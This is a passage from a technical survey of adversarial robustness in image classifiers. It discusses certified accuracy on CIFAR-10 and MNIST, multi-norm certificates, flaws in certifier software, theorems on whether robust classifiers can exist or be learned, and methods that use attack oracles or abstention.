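On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues' largest network, trained with generated images, has 92.7% clean accuracy and 55.8% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, or 0.42. The top network on RobustBench has 87.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at the larger radius of 0.5, so the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is at least 31 points at 0.42.

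More data narrows the gap slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set raises certified accuracy by about 5%. Architecture is another obstacle. Standard attention, the kind used in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant because it computes its weights from the same input it applies them to. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, although transformers have the highest recorded accuracy under attack.

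### Certificates for several norms at once

A certificate for one norm may imply a weak one for another, as the division by 388 shows. Croce and Hein looked for useful certificates in every norm in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019). The linear case shows why two norms can be enough. For a score s and weights w, the label is safe up to these radii:

- ε∞ = |s| / ‖w‖₁ for the largest single change
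- ε₁ = |s| / max|wᵢ| for the sum of absolute changes
- ε₂ = |s| / ‖w‖₂ for the Euclidean length

Let ε₁, ε₂ and ε∞ be an image's distances from a linear classifier's decision boundary in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. They equal the absolute value of the classifier's score divided by max|wᵢ|, ‖w‖₂ and ‖w‖₁, where w is the weight vector. Since wᵢ² ≤ |wᵢ| · max|wⱼ| for each weight, ‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖₁ · max|wᵢ|, and so ε₂ is at least √(ε₁ε∞). If ε₁ is 1 and ε∞ is 0.1, every change of Euclidean length below 0.316 is also safe. A ReLU network is linear around an image until some unit switches, so Croce and Hein could extend this kind of argument to networks. They trained networks to keep both the decision boundary and the switching points far from the training images in ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

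Their tests also show that a certificate for one norm can prove little about other norms. One MNIST network, trained with Wong and Kolter's method for ℓ∞ certificates, had a proven error of at most 4.4% under ℓ∞ changes. Attacks in ℓ1 and ℓ2 raised its error only to 3.6% and 2.8%, but the proofs could not rule out an error of 100% in either norm.

*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) trains on interval bounds for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations together. For each image, the loss uses the norm with the worse bound, and an added term keeps the two norms' bounds similar on images that already have certificates. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its last column counts only images with certificates for all three norms.

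| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 1.0 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| ℓ2 only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| Both, from scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| Both, starting from the ℓ∞ network | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

The last network certifies almost as many images for all three norms as for ℓ∞ alone, but it mislabels about 60% of unaltered images. Jiang and colleagues also certified their networks against small rotations, shears and changes of scale and brightness, none of which were used in training. Averaged over three sets of these changes, certified accuracy was 28.1% for the ℓ∞ network and 34.9% for the best combined one. Neither single-norm network certified any CIFAR-10 images against a patch of 2 × 2 pixels, while the best combined method certified 16.0%.

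### What a certificate leaves out

Useful certificates cover only small changes compared with those an attacker could make to a real object. A sticker occupying 50 × 50 pixels that changes each color value by half the brightness range produces a change of Euclidean length 43, far larger than any radius in the ImageNet table. The certificate does not cover such a change, so the network may fail on it.

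On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet either mislabels or has no certificate for about 60% of the test images, and an attacker who can choose the image will choose one of those.

A proof can guarantee a wrong answer if the perturbation set includes images that look like a different object. For example, if an allowed change makes a horse look like a dog, as happened in Bartoldson and colleagues' test with human judges, a certificate for the original picture guarantees that the network will still answer "horse".

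A certificate can be wrong even when its mathematics is sound, because the software that computes it can have flaws. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who wrote a certifier for Lipschitz networks and verified its code in a proof-checking programming language. Tobler and colleagues also found exploitable flaws in the reference software for GloRo, an earlier certifier. In one demonstration, that software certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share of the images.

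One common flaw comes from the power method, which estimates a layer's largest stretch by repeated multiplication. Its estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. If the true L is 1.25 and the program uses 1.0, it reports a radius of 0.5 when the proof supports only 0.4. Other procedures approach the true value from above and avoid this error. Rounding raises a similar concern for LipNeXt, which trains in low-precision arithmetic, because its certificates assume exactly orthogonal matrices.

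## Proofs about what no training method can achieve

Every certificate covers a specified set of perturbations. No useful classifier can withstand every possible perturbation, because a picture of a cat can be changed into any other picture, including one of a truck. A classifier that keeps its label under every change must therefore give every picture the same label, which on CIFAR-10 means 10% accuracy.

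Robustness to "all attacks" can only mean robustness to every change that preserves an image's true label. This goal is consistent, since a classifier that labelled every image correctly would meet it. But nobody has a formula for this set of changes, and Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues proved in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that finding the right measure of similarity between images is as hard as classifying them.

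A distance between images is aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with another label. With such a distance for handwritten digits, one labelled example of each digit would be enough to label every new image correctly, by copying the label of the closest example. An aligned distance is therefore enough to build a perfect classifier. Learned distances such as LPIPS, which perceptual adversarial training uses, can only approximate an aligned distance.

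### Resisting meaningless changes and noticing meaningful ones

A classifier can be too sensitive, changing its label when the true label stays the same, or too invariant, keeping its label when the true label changes. With a misaligned distance, no single radius prevents both errors. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change of Euclidean length 19. Random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A classifier that resists every change of length 19 has to label the pineapple a goldfinch, and one that resists only shorter changes may mislabel the noisy photograph.

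They tested this on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the test digit to look more like it. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. At least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 21 of the altered digits at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, and for 37 at a radius of 0.4. When one of the researchers altered digits by hand, people agreed on a new label for 26% and 88% of them at the same two radii.

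One network in the test was proven to keep the original, correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any change up to 0.4. It gave the original label to 96 of the 100 altered digits but agreed with people's labels on only 63. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but the label it guarantees is wrong for many of these images.

On the digits that people relabelled at 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network trained with PGD never did. Agreement fell as the training radius grew, and even networks trained at radii below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended one.

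These results affect scores at the customary MNIST radius of 0.3. AD-CERT's student network has certificates for 93.98% of test digits at that radius. If people relabel 21% of digits after an allowed change, at least 15% of the digits must be both certified and relabeled. For each of these, the certificate guarantees that the network keeps the original label after a change that leads people to choose a different one. The 21% comes from only 100 digits, so the 15% is a rough figure.

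Training can produce such over-robust networks without hurting ordinary accuracy because the dataset has regularities that the general task lacks. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and the number of bright pixels predicts an 8 fairly well there, though it would be a poor guide to eights in general. Small changes can alter the correct label of a photograph too. Tramèr and colleagues cite an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower curtain, and the human judges in Bartoldson and colleagues' study found changed labels at 8/255.

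### Adversarial examples on widely spread data

Other proofs address whether any classifier could be robust for a given distance measure and radius. Several rely on the fact that, in spaces with many dimensions, widening a region slightly can make it cover almost the whole space.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied two classes of points on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet PGD found misclassified points that were on average only 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

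They proved that if a model's accuracy on the inner sphere is p, the average distance to its nearest error is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, for any kind of model. The argument runs as follows:

1. Among all error regions of a given size, a round cap cut off by a plane is the farthest from the other points on average.
2. Each coordinate of a random point on the sphere roughly follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n, or 0.045 for n = 500. Nearly all points therefore lie close to the equator, halfway between the cap's pole and the opposite one.
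3. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere starts 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 0.10. A typical point reaches it by moving about that far.

If the model errs on one point in a million, the cap starts at 0.21. Ten thousand times fewer errors only double the distance.

The theorem does not limit a classifier with no errors. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) note in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* that one is easy to build for this dataset by measuring each point's distance from the centre. With a cut-off at 1.15, it withstands any move shorter than 0.15. Gilmer and colleagues also found that the bound does not transfer directly to MNIST. They constructed an error region that covers 1% of the digits at an average distance of 6.59, whereas the errors of an ordinary network that mislabelled 0.7% of digits lay at an average distance of 1.3. The shape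 of the data therefore allows much more robustness at that error rate.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that also covers classifiers with no errors on the data. They treat images as points in a cube whose n sides are the pixel values from 0 to 1. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random image of that class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε, with a probability of at least

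1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

Here U is the highest density the class reaches anywhere, compared with a class spread evenly over the cube, for which U is 1. The proof starts from the region with other labels, which fills at least half of the cube. Widening that region by ε leaves out a fraction of at most exp(−2πε²)/(2πε) of the cube's volume. Only images in the part left out are safe, and at most U times that fraction of the class's images can lie there.

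For an evenly spread class and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.97%. The diagonal of the CIFAR-10 cube has length 55, so a move of 1 is short. But the result depends heavily on U. If the images of a class fill only half the range of every pixel value, U is 2 to the power 3,072, and the formula gives a positive probability only when ε exceeds about 18. The customary ℓ2 radius is 0.5. Real photographs are probably much more concentrated, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. For ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, the formula gives a negative value even when U is 1, so it doesn't rule anything out.

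High dimension alone does not make robustness harder. Shafahi and colleagues proved that replacing every MNIST pixel with a 2 × 2 block of copies exactly doubles both the Euclidean distance needed to fool all possible classifiers and the Euclidean length of the images themselves. They conclude that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the distance. The monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise treats the sphere bound as a warning about geometry that leaves open whether classifiers can be robust on real images.

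*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends the geometric method to convolutional networks with random weights. Training starts from such weights and then changes them, so the result does not establish which networks training can reach.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated, meaning that nearly all images of at least one class lie in a region with an exponentially small volume. To be safe, an image must lie inside the region the classifier assigns to its class, at least ε from the edge, and in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume lies near its edge. For example, removing the outer 1% of a ball's radius in 3,072 dimensions leaves about 4 parts in 100 trillion of its volume.

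Concentrating each class in a small region does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could share the same region. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier does exist if the regions also stay apart when widened by 2ε. In one of their examples on a sphere, the density of a class rises without limit towards a single point, so the bound of Shafahi and colleagues places no limit on robustness. A single hyperplane separates the classes robustly in this example.

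People still recognise photographs after small changes, so Pal and colleagues infer that natural images are probably concentrated. This inference relies on human vision being a robust classifier, so it cannot show that a machine can learn one. Their general proof also gives no method for building one.

### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved that on some data the loss of clean accuracy remains even with unlimited training images. Their dataset has the same form as the one in Tramèr and Boneh's proof about conflicting norms, with one strong feature that is right 95% of the time and many weak ones. If each of 10,000 weak features equals 0.03 times the label plus the same noise as before, the sign of their average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may shift every value by 0.06 can give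 that average the wrong sign.

The theorem states that a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ against this attacker. To see why, take 100 inputs, of which 95 have a correct strong feature and 5 have a wrong one. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes one error, so it must label at least four of those five correctly, using the weak features instead of the strong one. The attacker reverses the weak features of the other 95 inputs. These then look exactly like the five but have the opposite labels, so the classifier gets at most a fifth of them right, and its robust accuracy is at most 19%. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%, while a classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

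In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) dispute that photographs behave like this. The noise makes the classes overlap in the artificial dataset, so they checked whether classes overlap in real ones. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two images with different labels. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

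| Dataset | Between two training images | Between a test and a training image | Radius in their experiments | Smaller distance divided by radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 36 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. In every row, the distance is more than twice the attack radius.

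Yang and colleagues proved that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate under every change of size r. It picks the class closest to the image. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. After a change of size r, it is still within r of its own class and at least r from the others, so the correct class is never farther away than another.

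The theorem requires the distance to every image a class could contain, not just the collected ones. With a finite training set, the rule becomes roughly "copy the label of the nearest training image", and the proof does not guarantee that this works on new photographs.

Separation between the classes in a dataset also doesn't determine how people would label images that lie between those in the dataset. MNIST classes are far enough apart to allow perfect robustness at a radius of 0.3 by the dataset's own labels, but people gave a different label to a fifth of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered within that radius. The two results are consistent because the altered digits are not in MNIST. Yang and colleagues have a good reply to the claim that clean accuracy must fall on these benchmarks, but their reply doesn't resolve the problem of excessive invariance.

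They attribute the loss seen in practice to poor generalization. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had about 93% robust accuracy on its training images and 43.51% on test images. Dropout, which sets random internal values to zero during training, raised the robust accuracy of a TRADES network on SVHN from 54.37% to 62.41%, and its clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the loss to poor generalization and emphasizes the amount of training data.

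A different definition of robustness can produce a different trade-off. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) considers a given corruption instead of the worst allowed change. If the corruption leaves a classifier's label unchanged less than half the time, higher clean accuracy can mean lower accuracy on corrupted inputs, because the corruption turns more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. This cannot happen with worst-case robust accuracy, since an attacker has no reason to correct a wrong answer.

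### Robust classifiers that are infeasible to learn

Even where a robust classifier exists, training may fail to find it. Bubeck and colleagues list four possible reasons why known methods leave classifiers vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has discovered the right algorithm.

Some proofs suggest that a shortage of data is not the main obstacle to learning a robust classifier. If a list of candidate classifiers contains a robust one, a learner can test every candidate on the training images and keep the best. The number of images needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so squaring the number of candidates only doubles the number of images. The difficulty is the time it takes to test every candidate.

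Their main theorem describes a task on which this computation appears unavoidable. The data look like Gaussian noise except in a few hidden directions, where the two classes lie far apart. These directions are very hard to detect because, even along them, the classes match the average, the spread and many finer statistics of Gaussian noise. A simple linear rule separates the classes on clean data but is not robust. A classifier that withstands large perturbations exists, and a modest number of examples is enough to determine it, but finding even a slightly robust one takes exponentially many steps.

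The proof covers algorithms that learn only from averages over the data, each known with a small error. These include gradient descent, because a training gradient is an average over images. The proof does not cover nearest-neighbour methods, although Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for them too. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) removes the restriction by relying on a standard cryptographic assumption instead. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) describes a task on bit strings where a fast classifier can withstand a constant number of flipped bits, but learning any useful robust classifier is infeasible.

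All of these tasks are artificial, and nobody has shown that the robust features in photographs are hidden in this way. The theorems prove that a robust classifier can exist and still be infeasible to learn, but they don't prove that this explains the errors of today's networks.

Computational hardness can also protect a defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs problems in which adversarial examples exist but attackers with limited computing power rarely find them. Image classifiers have no proven protection of this kind. Masking gradients seemed to protect them in this way until better attacks found the adversarial examples.

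### Learning without knowing the perturbation set

If nobody can write down the right perturbation set, training might still learn from an attacker who knows it. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, give the learner an attack oracle. The learner submits a classifier and a labelled image, and the oracle either returns an allowed change that fools the classifier or confirms that none exists. Their simplest method has four steps:

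1. Start with any classifier and an empty list of mistakes.
2. Submit the current classifier to the oracle with each training image in turn.
3. Whenever the oracle returns a misclassified image, add it to the list with its correct label and update the classifier on the list.
4. Stop after a full pass in which the oracle finds nothing.

This resembles adversarial training, but here the attack always finds an error if one exists, and the update rule has a known limit on its mistakes. That limit, the Littlestone dimension, is the largest number of mistakes that any sequence of examples can force on the best update rule. Suppose the classifier is a brightness threshold with 1,024 possible positions. If the rule always guesses the middle of the remaining range, each mistake removes at least half of the remaining positions, so it makes at most ten mistakes. If the threshold can be any real number,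 some sequence of examples can force mistakes indefinitely.

Montasser and colleagues proved that learning with a perfect attack oracle is possible exactly when this dimension is finite. A network with 10 million weights of 32 bits each has a dimension of at most 320 million. The number of training images needed for the simple method's guarantee is proportional to the dimension, so it could be in the billions. The best update rule would have to track every possible setting of the weights.

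The basic guarantee also assumes that some classifier in the family withstands the whole unknown set. A version without this assumption bounds the error at about twice the best achievable. The perfect oracle is harder to obtain, because someone still has to build the perturbation set into it. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that such an oracle is generally intractable even for simple sets. PGD is an imperfect oracle, and no exact oracle exists for "images that look the same to people". Montasser and colleagues add that no formal guarantee is known for adversarial training itself, even against future attacks from the set used in training.

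With an imperfect attacker, their guarantee covers only future attacks by the same attacker, and only if that attacker does not adapt. They also analyse a classifier that keeps learning after deployment, receiving the correct label after every successful attack. The number of successful attacks then cannot exceed the Littlestone dimension, whatever the attacker does. This setting formalises the practice of updating a model as new attacks appear, but for the network above the limit is 320 million successful attacks.

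*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) places no limit on the attacker's changes, but it lets the classifier abstain and see a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before answering. Both are necessary. A classifier that can't abstain has to guess on inputs unlike anything in training. If the classifier doesn't see the batch, an attacker can find one misclassified input and submit it thousands of times, and each copy looks normal on its own.

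Their algorithm first trains a classifier in the usual way. It then searches the same family of classifiers for a second one that agrees with the first on the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It rejects the inputs on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no such classifier. If the true labelling belongs to the family, it is one of the candidates, so the search cannot end while the first classifier still makes many errors on the accepted inputs.

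With n training inputs and n test inputs, the share of errors in the test batch and the share of unaltered inputs that the algorithm rejects are each at most about √(2d·log₂(2n)/n). Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, the bound is about 6%. For d = 1 million, a bound of 5% would require about 29 billion training inputs and as many test inputs, and large image networks have more than 1 million weights. The bound also requires training to find the exact best classifier in the family, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network.

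The assumption that some classifier in the family is always right also matters. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best classifier errs on a share η of inputs, no method can guarantee errors and rejections below the order of √η, so a 1% error rate in the best classifier can lead to errors and rejections of around 10%. Their experiments used small images of handwritten letters, where the simplest version of the method was accurate and mostly rejected repeated errors or capital letters absent from training.

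No theorem can limit how many attacked inputs the classifier rejects, because an attacker can replace the whole batch with noise. Such rejections may be acceptable for a filter that screens uploaded pictures, where staff can review the rejected ones later. A car that reads road signs as they appear has no batch to compare them with and little time to abstain.
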